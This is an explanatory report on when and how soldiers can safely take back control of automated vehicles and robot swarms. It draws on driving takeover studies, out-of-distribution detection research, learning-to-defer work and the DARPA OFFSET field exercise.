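Most data on how long a handback takes come from cars. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined data from 4,556 participants in 129 studies. They measured the time from an alert, or from the event itself, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. This time averaged 2.72 seconds, and the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

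Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds to the time drivers took to take over. Drivers were one second faster the second time they had to take over. They were 1.35 seconds slower when they had more time available, probably because they used it to take over more carefully, by checking the mirrors or adjusting their position.

Mentally demanding tasks didn't significantly delay drivers in taking back control. But the studies measured when drivers touched the controls, not whether they did the right thing, so they don't show that an overloaded soldier would respond safely. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which drivers under high mental workload and time pressure responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously.

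Understanding the scene takes longer. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017), 34 people watched video clips of motorway traffic lasting between 1 and 20 seconds. After each clip, they placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and indicated whether each was faster or slower than their own. They got better at placing the cars as the clips got longer, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, and their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. They were watching the road from the start of each clip and had no other task.

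Other experiments found similar times. Lu, Happee and de Winter cite research in which visually distracted drivers needed about seven seconds to regain awareness. In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, drivers resumed control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard might appear. They needed at least eight seconds to anticipate hazards as well as drivers who had been in control throughout.

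In *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, Schwarz, Brown and colleagues put 20 drivers in a moving simulator and gave them a trivia quiz to play while the car drove itself. After an alert, drivers took control in 4.13 seconds on average, but it could take 20 seconds or more before they watched the road normally and up to 30 seconds before their steering settled. A driver could therefore be in control for 15 to 25 seconds without being fully ready to drive.

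Designers also have to allow for people who are slow to take back control. EE World reports that Eriksson and Stanton found takeover times between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds when nothing was urgent. Zhang and colleagues point out that crash risk depends on the slowest responses rather than the average. Zhang's averages also leave out drivers who never responded.

### From one car to several robots

Taking back control is harder for the sergeant than for a driver, who sits in the car, feels it move and has only one vehicle to think about. The sergeant must first work out which vehicle needs her attention, where it is and what task it was carrying out.

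Distance can also make it harder to take back control. In *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, Bogg, Birrell and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on operating automated vehicles remotely. They describe delayed and unreliable communications, divided attention, poorer situation awareness and less ability to intervene in time, and therefore question commercial plans for one person to supervise more than 30 vehicles. Mutzenich (2022) considers some loss of awareness inevitable for remote operators. She and her colleagues also wrote that remote operators will probably need longer to understand a scene, according to a summary by Royal Holloway (2021).

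The biggest difference between these drivers and the sergeant may be what they have to stop doing. The drivers could put down a quiz or a game without consequence. The sergeant may be reporting casualties or returning fire, and that work still has to be done when a vehicle requests her help. The order of the driving results probably applies to her too, since anyone can touch a control before understanding a scene, but the figures are best treated as minimums.

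### The time a safe handback needs

A handback to a moving vehicle is safe only if the warning arrives early enough:

warning time > time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act + link delay

The link delay includes both the time for the alert and video to reach the soldier and the time for her command to reach the vehicle.

Suppose a vehicle travelling at 5 metres per second detects trouble 60 metres ahead. It will get there in 12 seconds. The sergeant needs three seconds to notice the alert, eight to understand the scene, two to decide and one to act, and the radio link adds two. These invented times total 16 seconds, so her command would arrive four seconds too late.

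The vehicle should therefore stop instead of requesting that she take over while it moves. If it can brake at 2 metres per second squared, it stops from 5 metres per second in 5²/(2 × 2), or about six metres. Once it has stopped, it can request help without a deadline.

Slowing down may be enough. At 3 metres per second, the vehicle takes 20 seconds to cover 60 metres, which is four seconds more than she needs. The highest speed that leaves enough time is 60 metres divided by 16 seconds, or 3.75 metres per second. To keep going at 5 metres per second, the vehicle would have to detect trouble from at least 80 metres away.

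If a second vehicle needs help at the same moment and the sergeant spends 20 seconds on the first, the warning for the second must come 36 seconds ahead, or 180 metres at the original speed. Overloaded soldiers also take longer to notice that a vehicle needs help. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, unnoticed drones waited 264 seconds on average. A ground vehicle moving at 5 metres per second would travel more than a kilometre in that time.

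Link delay still causes problems after the handback. With a delay of one second in each direction, the sergeant sees the vehicle five metres behind its actual position, and it moves another five metres before it receives her command. She would do better to give it a route than to steer it. Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, had 23 people help up to four automated vehicles at once by planning paths, guiding trajectories or setting waypoints. People clearly preferred planning paths and resolved the fewest requests by guiding trajectories. A good interface might therefore shorten the time to decide and act, though it can't help someone who hasn't noticed the request.

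### Too little to do

Soldiers can also miss a request because nothing has happened for hours. In *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, Hart (2010) had people supervise four simulated vehicles on a four-hour mission to find, track and destroy targets. Only one new target became available each hour. Participants worked in groups of three, but on separate missions, and could read, eat, talk or use the internet. Thirty of the 39 participants produced usable data.

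The mission required them to work for only 1.87 percent of the time, or about four and a half minutes. They worked for 11.4 percent, or about 27 minutes, mostly by replanning and creating searches that the mission didn't require. Even so, they were distracted for 44 percent of the time. They gave the mission their full attention for 34 percent and divided their attention for the rest. The share of time they gave it their full attention fell over the first three hours and then levelled off.

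Low workload didn't always lead to poor results. The winner gave the mission her full attention 75 percent of the time. The runner-up scored almost as well despite spending about two hours in a political argument. During the argument, he turned back to his screen about once every 86 seconds. Regular checking may work nearly as well as constant attention, at least when events unfold slowly. If the sergeant checked only every 86 seconds, she would usually miss her 12-second warning unless an alarm caught her attention.

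Giving a bored soldier more to do could also make the robots worse at some tasks. People who interacted more with the system found and destroyed targets better, but the vehicles tracked targets less well because these people kept interrupting the automatic planning.

Hart did not make the automation fail, so her experiment tests attention rather than recovery from failure. But it suggests that an ambush after a quiet patrol is especially dangerous, because the soldier may go from too little work to too much within seconds, without having followed what the vehicles were doing.

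### Which remedies help

One remedy is to give people the task back from time to time. In a 1996 flight simulation, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy returned an automated engine-monitoring task to some participants for ten minutes. After the task was automated again, these participants noticed more of the automation's failures than those who had not been given it back.

Hancock (2013) warns in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* that each return to manual control has a drawback. If the sergeant takes back each of six vehicles once every ten minutes and needs 16 seconds to catch up each time, she spends 16 percent of her time catching up (96 of every 600 seconds). Periodic manual control therefore suits quiet periods, with one vehicle at a time.

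Hancock tested leaving part of the task with the person permanently, which avoids the need to switch control. Twelve pilots flew a simulator and watched for warning lights and abnormal gauges while software handled targets. They responded to the lights and gauges faster when they released the weapons themselves than when the software did that too. Hancock sees this as support for leaving weapon release to pilots. But he had told the pilots that after the fully automatic flight he would ask how many targets the software had correctly destroyed, and keeping count may have slowed their responses.

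Early warning helps if people notice and use it. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, people responded about 1.4 seconds faster to alerts with sound or vibration than to purely visual ones, though few of the studies compared the two. Vibration might work better than sound for a soldier who is already listening to voices in both ears.

Staged warnings give people longer to prepare, but they may not use the extra time. In Schwarz and colleagues' simulator, drivers got a mild alert 30 seconds before a motorway exit and more urgent alerts 10 and 20 seconds later. The largest group took over an average of 22.37 seconds after the first alert, just over two seconds after the most urgent one. They may have kept doing the quiz for most of the early warning. Asking the sergeant to do something small at the first alert, such as opening the vehicle's video, would help her start following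 the scene before she has to act.

Control itself could also return in stages. The vehicle could first show the sergeant its route, then let her choose another, and let her steer only if she still needed to. It could avoid collisions throughout, including during the 15 to 25 seconds when a person may have control without full awareness. Schwarz and colleagues staged the warnings rather than the control, so their results support the reason for this design but don't test the design itself.

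A summary of what the sergeant missed might help her understand the situation sooner. Lu and colleagues found that people soon see where things are but take much longer to judge how fast they are moving, so a useful summary would show which people and vehicles are moving, and in which direction. Zhang and colleagues found that alerts pointing towards the hazard didn't speed up takeovers, but note that such alerts may still improve what people do next. However, the summary comes from the same software that is having difficulty. If the software hasn't recognised a man lying in the road, the summary will leave him out, and the sergeant may trust it because she is in a hurry. Raw video from the last few seconds would take longer to understand but would be less likely to leave him out.

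Practice with failures is probably the cheapest remedy. In earlier studies that Manzey and colleagues describe, between 21 and 75 percent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis from an automated aid. People who had never seen the aid fail in training were more inclined to trust it without checking. This finding and the one-second gain among drivers taking over for the second time are good reasons to make vehicles fail unexpectedly during soldiers' exercises.

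### When a soldier should step back in

Handing control back to the sergeant is easiest to justify when the vehicle can stop safely and wait, because she can finish what she is doing, look at the scene for as long as she needs and choose a route. If the vehicle has to keep moving, she must be able to drop her other work, and the warning must be long enough for a slow response, not just an average one. It also helps if she has been making some of the vehicle's decisions or checking on it regularly.

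The soldier must also be likely to do better than the machine once she takes over. With the invented error rates used earlier, handing control back to an overloaded soldier in an unfamiliar situation reduces errors only if the handback adds less than 25 percentage points to her error rate. The example assumed that it adds 30, so handing back would increase errors. The driving experiments suggest that a longer warning reduces the number of errors a handback adds, so a few more seconds of warning could make handing back the better choice.

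Most of these conditions don't hold in an ambush. The sergeant can't drop her other work, the link may be poor and several vehicles may need her at once. The vehicles should then slow down or stop where that is safe, keep avoiding collisions on their own, and prompt her for a route rather than for steering. For places where stopping would expose a vehicle to fire, she could choose a fallback before the mission, such as reversing along the track it has just driven. Even so, the vehicle must detect that it is in trouble while it still has room to stop.

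## Tests of machines in situations they were not trained for

A vehicle can stop in time only if its software detects the hazard ahead, or at least detects that it can no longer interpret its sensor data. Researchers test both abilities by putting machines in unfamiliar conditions.

Driving software learns mostly from examples recorded on roads. *Advancing Off-Road Autonomous Driving* (2025), which introduces a large off-road dataset, reports that this limits how well models cope elsewhere. A convoy that turns onto a ploughed field may therefore already face a distribution shift, meaning conditions that differ from its software's training data. A vehicle with a cracked lens, or a drone looking for tanks hidden under branches, may face one too.

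### Fog, camouflage and a new camera angle

Fog is fairly easy to study because researchers can add it to existing images in measured amounts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained a detector on clear footage of drones filmed from the ground, then tested it on the same scenes at ten levels of artificial fog. Between clear air and the thickest fog, the detector lost 96 percent of its score on a standard measure of how well it finds objects and draws boxes around them. Most of the loss came in light to moderate fog, so a soldier who doubts the machine only once visibility looks terrible may do so too late.

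*A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) found that adding foggy images to a detector's training data raised its score by up to 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1 and reduced its accuracy in clear air by only 9.1 percent. The detector still failed in extreme fog. Training on fog was more reliable than cleaning up the image before detection.

The 96 percent figure may overstate the problem. The artificial fog was densest in the middle of the picture, where most of the drones were. The detector, YOLOv5m, is also old, although earlier tests had found it better than its successors in bad weather. Real smoke drifts, so a vehicle might get a clear view one second and none the next.

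Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on pictures of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. It did substantially worse on real pictures of camouflaged vehicles. When they used image-generating AI to add camouflage to the training pictures, the detector's score rose by 20.1 points out of 100 for vehicles covered in foliage and 14.4 for netting. It rose by only 4.4 points for multi-spectral camouflage, which is meant to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor, even after they trained the image generator further.

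Most vehicles in these pictures were close and easy to see, but similar types were hard to tell apart. The types included the American M1A2 tank and the Russian T-90, so confusing two types could mean mistaking a friend for an enemy.

A change of viewpoint can be enough to make a machine unreliable. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes a 2021 test in which the US Air Force gave an experimental target recogniser data from a sensor that looked at an angle, then data from one that looked almost straight down. The recogniser was right about 25 percent of the time on the second set of data.

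Larger systems have had similar trouble. Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures published in 2024 for Maven, the US military's main AI targeting platform. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time overall, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and less than 30 percent of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. Analysts presumably do worse in those conditions too, so the gap between them and Maven there is unclear. Maven may have improved since.

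### Rough ground and missing sensors

Kotian, Subramanyan and Sundaram (2026), in *MAMMOTH*, sent a ground robot through five off-road sites that were new to its software, some of them in dense woodland without clear trails. The software combines data from an ordinary camera, a thermal camera and a laser scanner with the robot's speed.

By day, the robot collided 0.7 times a minute, or about once every 70 metres at its average speed of 0.8 metres per second. It reached 33 percent of its goals. Two general navigation models that relied on the ordinary camera reached between 10 and 20 percent and collided more often. Extra training on off-road data didn't reliably help them. After it, one model, NoMaD, reached 20 percent of its goals, up from 17, but its collisions rose from 1.3 to 2.1 a minute.

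Kotian and colleagues also tested the robot with sensors switched off. Daytime collisions rose from 0.7 to 1.1 a minute without the ordinary camera and to 1.2 without the laser scanner. With the ordinary camera as its only view of the surroundings, the robot had 1.5 collisions a minute by day and 1.7 at night. Each of these tests lasted only 12 minutes, so small differences mean little. For example, the robot collided less often at night without its thermal camera, but that result is based on about six collisions.

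The software handled a missing sensor partly because sensors had been randomly blanked out during its training, so the situation wasn't really new. A dead sensor is also an easy case. A sensor with mud on its lens or a jammed signal keeps sending data, and the software has to detect that the data is wrong.

### When an enemy causes the shift

In June 2026, photographs showed Russian military trucks painted in black-and-white stripes. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint makes the trucks look unlike the images used to train Ukrainian drones' software. He said a person can easily see through the disguise, but the software would need retraining on thousands of pictures of striped trucks, and the Russians could then change the pattern. A truck with swirls instead of stripes had already appeared.

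Nobody has published figures on how well the paint works, but Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* gives an average recognition range of 1 kilometre in combat, compared with up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. It adds that software can counter some decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, so handing control back to a soldier won't always put the better observer in charge.

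Test results are harder to use when an enemy can adapt. A detector that misses 5 percent of vehicles in a test may miss a much larger share in battle, because an enemy who discovers what the missed vehicles had in common can make all of his trucks look like them.

### How far general-purpose models have narrowed the gap

Many newer robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers hope that training on large and varied data will make these models less sensitive to change.

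A common test is LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. A harder version, LIBERO-Plus, changes one thing at a time. *LoopVLA* (2026) lists seven: the layout of objects, the camera's viewpoint, the robot's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background and sensor noise. *APT* (2026) reports these success rates for a recent model:

| Condition | Success rate |
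|---|---|
| Familiar tasks (original LIBERO) | 96.1% |
| Changed lighting | 93.6% |
| Changed background | 92.3% |
| Changed object layout | 80.1% |
| Changed instruction | 77.6% |
| Changed starting position | 63.1% |

A simulated robot arm now performs almost as well in unfamiliar lighting and against unfamiliar backgrounds as it does in familiar ones, but it still fails more than a third of the time when it starts in an unusual position. A vehicle tilted in a ditch is also in an unusual position, though results for a simulated arm may not apply to it.

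Combined changes are a bigger worry, because an ambush changes the light, the obstacles and the view at once. If changes in lighting, layout and starting position each reduced APT's success by the same proportion in combination as they do alone, APT would succeed about 51 percent of the time. The true figure could be lower. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) reports that a model may fail under a combination of changes even when it can handle each one separately.

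Robots can also fail when instructions are reworded. In *Colosseum V2* (2026), rewording that kept an instruction's meaning cut the success rate of the two-armed version of π0.5, a general-purpose model, by 64 percent. This matters because a sergeant under fire won't phrase her orders the way she did in training. Another model, ACT, was barely affected by any change of wording, probably because it did not use the instruction at all. A robot that ignores orders would be worse than one that sometimes misunderstands them.

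### How software can register its own limits

It would help if a machine could signal when it is in a situation it was not trained for. Engineers have four main methods for this, but all of them can indicate that the machine is right when it is wrong.

The simplest measure is a confidence score. A recogniser gives a raw score to each category it was trained on, then converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. Suppose a vehicle's software has only the categories "wall", "bush" and "truck", and it gives a cloud of smoke raw scores of 4, 1 and 0. The usual formula gives "wall" a confidence of e⁴/(e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰), or 94 percent. Smoke isn't one of the categories, so the percentage shows only that "wall" fits better than "bush" or "truck". The Air Force recogniser that was right 25 percent of the time reported 90 percent confidence.

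Engineers can instead train several models and treat disagreement between them as a warning. This works when the models respond differently to situations missing from their training data. But if they were all trained on the same clear-weather pictures, they may all classify smoke as a wall, and their agreement will make the wrong answer look reliable.

Another method measures how far a new scene is from the training data. For a single feature such as brightness, the distance is:

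distance = |new value − training average| / standard deviation

Real systems combine hundreds of features to measure how far a scene is from the training data, but this distance does not reliably indicate danger. A bright red barn is far from the training data but no threat to a vehicle, while a road with a buried mine looks like any other road.

The last approach predicts whether the task will succeed, without measuring how familiar the situation is. This is closest to what the sergeant needs to know. However, the predictor has to learn from past failures, so it can be just as wrong as the driving software about a danger that is new to both.

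### Comparing the warnings on real ground

In *CUSP*, Kang and Seo (2026) tested several of these signals on a wheeled robot at five off-road sites that were not in the training data. At these sites, a person took over because of a hazard 142 times. They tuned every method to give about ten false alarms an hour. They then counted the takeovers in which each method raised an alarm after continuing became unsafe, as judged by people watching video, but before the person stepped in.

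| What the alarm was based on | Events caught, out of 142 |
|---|---|
| Distance from normal images | 24 |
| Roughness of the ground plus novelty | 26 |
| Novelty plus the spread of the robot's possible actions | 21 |
| Predicted failure along the path | 26 |
| Predicted human intervention | 12 |
| CUSP: predicted moment when continuing becomes unsafe | 85 |

The older methods did best when bushes or tree trunks visibly filled the path. They mostly missed slopes and banks, where the way ahead looked drivable but the robot was starting to tip or slide.

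CUSP looks for a danger that builds up. Twice a second, the software scores the risk and works out how far the score, z, is above normal for that site. It then updates a running total, C:

C = max(0, previous C + z − 3)

A single reading of 6 adds 3 to the total, but that 3 disappears if the next reading is normal. Six readings of 5 in a row add 12. The alarm sounds when the total passes a threshold, so brief spikes are less likely to set it off than a sustained rise.

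The comparison somewhat favours CUSP, because only CUSP was trained on the kind of human judgement that defined success in the test. The same network caught 34 events when Kang and Seo trained it on the moment of intervention instead. At three of the sites a person was steering, and the software received the path the person went on to drive, which a robot wouldn't know in advance. But at the two sites where the robot drove itself, CUSP still caught 44 of 61 events, compared with 20 for the best alternative.

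Even so, it missed 57 of the 142 events, and at the sites with human steering, allowing more false alarms didn't raise the share it caught above about 60 percent. Kang and Seo suggest that the remaining events may be hazards that were rare in training. The warnings also gave little time to react. In 64 cases the alarm came more than two seconds before the person stepped in. That is useful to a vehicle that can brake by itself, but far too late for a sergeant who needs several seconds just to understand the scene.

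### Alerts that add to the overload

Even a much better detector would add to the sergeant's work. Suppose the sergeant has six robots, each of which judges one scene a minute, and one scene in 100 is unfamiliar. If the detector catches 90 percent of unfamiliar scenes and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others, the sergeant will get about 21 alerts an hour, of which about 18 will be false. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any detector of rare events.

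The robots judge 360 scenes an hour, of which 3.6 are unfamiliar and 356.4 are not.

- Real alerts: 3.6 × 0.90, or about 3 an hour
- False alerts: 356.4 × 0.05, or about 18 an hour
- Unfamiliar scenes without an alert: 3.6 × 0.10, or about one every three hours

Suppose a soldier gets 21 alerts an hour and only 15 percent of them are real. If each takes her 20 seconds to check, she spends seven minutes of every hour on alerts that are mostly false, and she may well stop looking carefully. A stricter detector that wrongly flagged 1 percent of familiar scenes and caught 60 percent of unfamiliar ones would send her only about six alerts an hour, but it would miss more unfamiliar scenes, about one every 42 minutes.

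Now suppose an ambush makes 30 percent of scenes unfamiliar. The original detector would issue about 110 alerts an hour, 89 percent of them correct. The soldier could now trust them, but at 20 seconds each they would take 61 percent of her time when she has none to spare. The detector would still miss about 11 unfamiliar scenes an hour. Self-monitoring therefore adds most to her workload when she is already overloaded.

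This invented detector produces about three false alarms per robot per hour, and real detectors are worse. Kang and Seo's results imply that, at three false alarms an hour, CUSP would catch 15 to 30 percent of events at the sites where a person was steering. At ten false alarms per robot per hour, a sergeant with six robots would get one every minute.

The example also spreads alerts evenly, but robots in the same place tend to need help at the same time. This happened to Waymo's driverless taxis in December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. The cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and so many requests arrived at once that they formed a backlog. Some cars waited so long that they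 added to congestion. A comment published by Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if the people helping treat each car separately.

Waymo's cars could handle most of these junctions, and the company had set up the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. It responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. It also paused the service and had the cars pull over, but a convoy under fire may not be able to stop.

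One way to reduce the soldier's load is to have the robot respond to an alert before passing it on to her. If the robot slows down by itself whenever its detector fires, a false alert delays it by a few seconds without distracting her. The robot would alert her only if it was still in difficulty after slowing down.

### A robot that learned when to ask

A robot could also ask for help less often by learning when a person can help. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026), a study from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tried this with a robot that explores unknown places while a person supervises it remotely.

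Alerts are usually triggered by a fixed rule. In this study, the rule sent an alert if the robot moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds, or if the area it had explored didn't grow for 10 seconds. The learned version was developed using recorded data from 134 simulated missions. It used the robot's recent speed, its progress and a map of nearby obstacles to estimate how well the robot would do by itself and how much a person's help would improve its performance. Training rewarded alerts that led to progress and penalised alerts that didn't.

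Twenty people, mostly novices, then supervised a real four-legged Spot robot outdoors. Each did three ten-minute sessions in random order, one with no alerts, one with alerts from the fixed rule and one with alerts from the learned rule. Throughout, they also had to check whether the robot had labelled objects correctly.

| Measure | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
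| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to useful help | none | 47% | 63% |
| Rated workload, out of 100 | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

With the learned rule, the robot explored 14 percent more ground than with the fixed rule and sent 37 percent fewer alerts. People also found the work less demanding, which is encouraging because they had a second task, as a soldier would. Several said that alerts helped most when they were busy checking objects.

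A single robot still produced 10.7 alerts in ten minutes, or more than one a minute. At that rate, six robots would produce an alert about every nine seconds. The training also did not account for how busy the person was. If the robot asked for help, got none and stayed stuck, it still received a small reward. It therefore learned when help is useful, but not when the person has time to give it. Jiang and colleagues leave the problem of several robots competing for one operator's attention to future work.

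The software learned in simulated tunnels and then worked on a real robot outdoors, so the test went beyond the training conditions in one respect. But the difficulties were much the same in both places: narrow gaps, obstacles, dead ends and going round in circles. Nobody added smoke, damaged a sensor or tried to deceive the robot.

Some of what the software learned might still apply after such changes, because a robot that has stopped moving is stuck whatever the reason. The dangerous case is a robot that keeps moving. A vehicle that fails to recognise a man lying in the road will keep driving towards him, and software that looks mainly for a lack of progress would not detect a need for help.

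### Whether the person's help is any good

Asking for help also assumes that the person will do better than the machine. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* with 27 people: 11 novices, 11 with intermediate experience and five experts. The participants watched the same recordings of a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. They could step in once per tunnel by giving the robot a new point to head for, and the researchers then ran the simulation forward to see how much more it explored.

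Novices stepped in earlier than the intermediate and expert groups, often as soon as the robot paused. Experts gave it more time to recover on its own. The robot covered more ground after help from the expert or intermediate group than it did alone, but help from novices made no significant difference. In one tunnel the robot did better without human help, because it had no serious trouble until late in the mission and most people interrupted it before then.

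Novices nevertheless rated their confidence about as highly as experts did, averaging 7.0 out of 10 compared with 6.8. The intermediate group averaged only 4.2. These averages come from the 19 people who answered the question.

The findings are tentative because the study had only five experts. The analysis also appears to treat the 108 runs as coming from 108 different people, which makes differences between the groups look more certain than they are. Still, the pattern is plausible, and it matters for armies that plan to give robots to soldiers after a short course. A sergeant who takes over too early gives attention to a robot that didn't need it. Most participants, especially novices, preferred the robot to ask for help, which would at least discourage needless interruptions if the robot asked at the right times.

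### Passing decisions to someone with a queue

Computer scientists study a general version of this problem under the name "learning to defer". A system either answers a question itself or passes it to a person, and it learns from data which cases to pass on. The basic rule resembles the comparison of expected errors described earlier, with a charge for the person's time:

ask the person if (machine's error rate − person's error rate) > cost of asking

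Early work treated the harm from asking a person for help as fixed. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), which concerns language models backed by human reviewers, the harm depends on how many cases are already waiting. Suppose a robot would be wrong 40 percent of the time and the sergeant it asks 10 percent, so that asking her reduces the error rate by 30 percentage points. If she needs 20 seconds per request, and every 20 seconds of waiting does as much harm as 10 points of error, asking is worthwhile only when fewer than three requests are ahead of the robot's. Otherwise, the robot should do the best it can on its own or stop.

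A rule like this would have helped with the San Francisco backlog, because cars would have asked for help less often as the queue grew. The same rule is uncomfortable in an ambush, when the queue is longest, because the robots would make more of the doubtful decisions themselves.

People also become less accurate as they work. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models how a person's accuracy changes with the amount of work she has already done, and limits her share of cases to between a minimum and a maximum. The maximum protects her from overload. The minimum might help with the out-of-the-loop problem, since she would keep making some decisions even on a quiet day. However, fatigue builds up over a shift, while the sergeant's overload can begin within seconds, so a count of past cases would show it too late.

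These systems also get human feedback only on the cases they pass to a person, a limitation that *To Defer or Not to Defer?* has to work around. If a vehicle mistakes smoke for a wall with high confidence and doesn't pass the case on, nobody corrects the error, and the vehicle gets no feedback that would lead it to pass on similar cases later. During exercises, an army could have the robots send a small random sample of their confident decisions to a rested soldier for checking. This would take some attention on a quiet day, but it could reveal mistakes that no confidence score would flag.

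## Field exercises and reports from units

In a field exercise, operators get tired, batteries run flat, radio links fail, and robots have to cope with wind and ditches. The operator and the robot can both run into trouble during the same exercise, which rarely happens in a laboratory. But no two runs are alike, so nobody can repeat a difficult period with control shifting earlier to see whether that would have helped.

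Instruments used in an exercise can show that a task is possible and record when strain rose. Soldiers' ratings and remarks reveal faults that engineers didn't think to measure, but soldiers can't report events they didn't notice. Commanders' statements show what a unit wants to do and may draw on months of experience, but commanders have to consider batteries, weight and money as well as attention.

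### One commander and about 100 robots

OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) was a DARPA programme on robot swarms for fighting in towns. Its final exercise took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, in a mock town that the US Army uses for training. Adams, Hamell and Walker measured the workload of the people who commanded one of the two swarms there in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023). That swarm was made up of small drones and ground vehicles that cost about $750 to $3,900 each.

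One commander at a time directed the swarm from a room in a cinder-block building, wearing a virtual-reality headset that displayed a model of the town and the robots in it. Before each mission, the team built a plan from ready-made tactics, which resemble plays. One tactic was to inspect the outside of a building. The commander released the plan in stages and added tactics as information came in. Software chose nearby robots with suitable cameras, and the robots worked out their own routes. A drone with a low battery could swap with a charged one without an order.

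One person could direct so many robots because the machines controlled nearly all the movement from the start. The commander's effort therefore depended more on the number of tactics than on the number of robots.

Sensors and software from the same family as SAHRTA estimated the commander's workload. Adams and colleagues counted an estimate of 60 or more out of 100 as overload. Over 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates reached that level, which amounts to about half an hour of overload in 17 hours. The paper reports this share as 3.2 percent, but it is 3.1 percent. Adams and colleagues apparently divided by the number of normal estimates instead of the total.

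The paper also describes the commanders as frequently crossing the overload threshold. Both descriptions are right because overload came in short bursts, and long stretches of normal workload lowered the average. At least one burst occurred in eight of the 12 shifts. The share varied a lot between shifts, as these six examples show. The robot counts are the numbers assigned to each shift, and not all of those robots moved.

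| Shift | Commander | Robots | Estimates showing overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 15:00, indoors because of rain | First | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 13 November | First | 74 real, 20 simulated | 2.2% |
| 16 November, with visitors | Second | 91 real, 30 simulated | 7.7% |
| 17 November, 12:00, with network failures | Second | Up to 118 real and 125 simulated | 6.1% |
| 18 November, 10:00 | Second | 27 real | 2.3% |
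| 18 November, 13:30 | Both | 140 real, 50 simulated | 0% (first commander only) |

The number of robots explains little of this. The highest share came from a shift with 26 simulated robots and no real ones. The tasks the commander had to do by hand seem to have mattered more.

### What overloaded the commanders

On 16 November, a large group of official visitors watched the first 35 minutes of the shift. When robots blocked one another's way, a commander would normally wait for the blockage to clear without intervening. With visitors watching, the second commander intervened within minutes, giving orders to free the robots and get the swarm moving over the town. During the visit, 16.2 percent of estimates showed overload, compared with 4.7 percent afterwards.

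The commander was therefore taking back work that the robots might have finished without help. That probably explains only part of the overload, since the team was also trying to keep as many robots as possible in the air. The commander also rated their stress at the maximum shortly before the start, and this stress appears to have raised the heart and breathing measurements that the software uses.

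The longest overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds and came the next day, when the commander had no real robots in the air. The mobile-phone network connecting the robots to the command post kept failing, and the commander was instead struggling to get a simulated swarm to accept commands.

A more serious problem arose that afternoon, when the team launched its real drones in the strongest gusts it had flown in, up to 28 miles an hour, and one older model began falling out of the sky. The commander's display had stopped updating, so the commander couldn't order the drones home, though colleagues kept asking the commander to do so. This was the closest the exercise came to the sergeant's ambush, because the wind was probably more than the drones could handle, and the commander was under strain and couldn't take back control.

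The first commander described a less dramatic version of the same problem. On shifts that mixed real and simulated drones, the software would assign either kind to a task, and a real drone taking off unexpectedly could have hurt the safety crew nearby. The commander therefore picked out simulated drones one by one, and felt "red lined" while doing it. The commander also said "we were flying blind" at other times, when position data arrived at least half a minute late.

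In both cases, the person took a task back because the machine had become unreliable, and the added work overloaded them. A trigger based only on workload would have returned the choice of drones to software that the commander had good reason not to trust.

The exercise also shows that asking people at intervals how busy they are can miss overload. An experimenter asked for ratings about every ten minutes. On 17 November, the rating due at 12:40 fell during a burst of overload, and the experimenter missed it because of distraction. The ratings on either side, at 12:34 and 12:50, work out at 18 and 30 out of 100. From those alone, the period would look easy, but it included the longest overload of the exercise.

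### How far the OFFSET result reaches

Both commanders had helped build the system. They had been on the team since 2017 and used the interface three to eight hours a week, so their results show what experts can do, not what a sergeant could do after a short course. Other people also changed the batteries, watched for hazards and relayed radio messages for them. The days were long and the room was often very cold, but the commanders weren't under fire and didn't have to defend themselves or lead a squad.

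The workload estimates didn't include a measurement of visual load, even though the commander's job depended heavily on sight. An eye tracker wouldn't fit under the headset, so the software used a fixed value from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. That value couldn't rise when the commander had more to look at, which probably hid some overload. The effect of stress on the heart and breathing measurements overstates overload, so the true share could be higher or lower than 3 percent.

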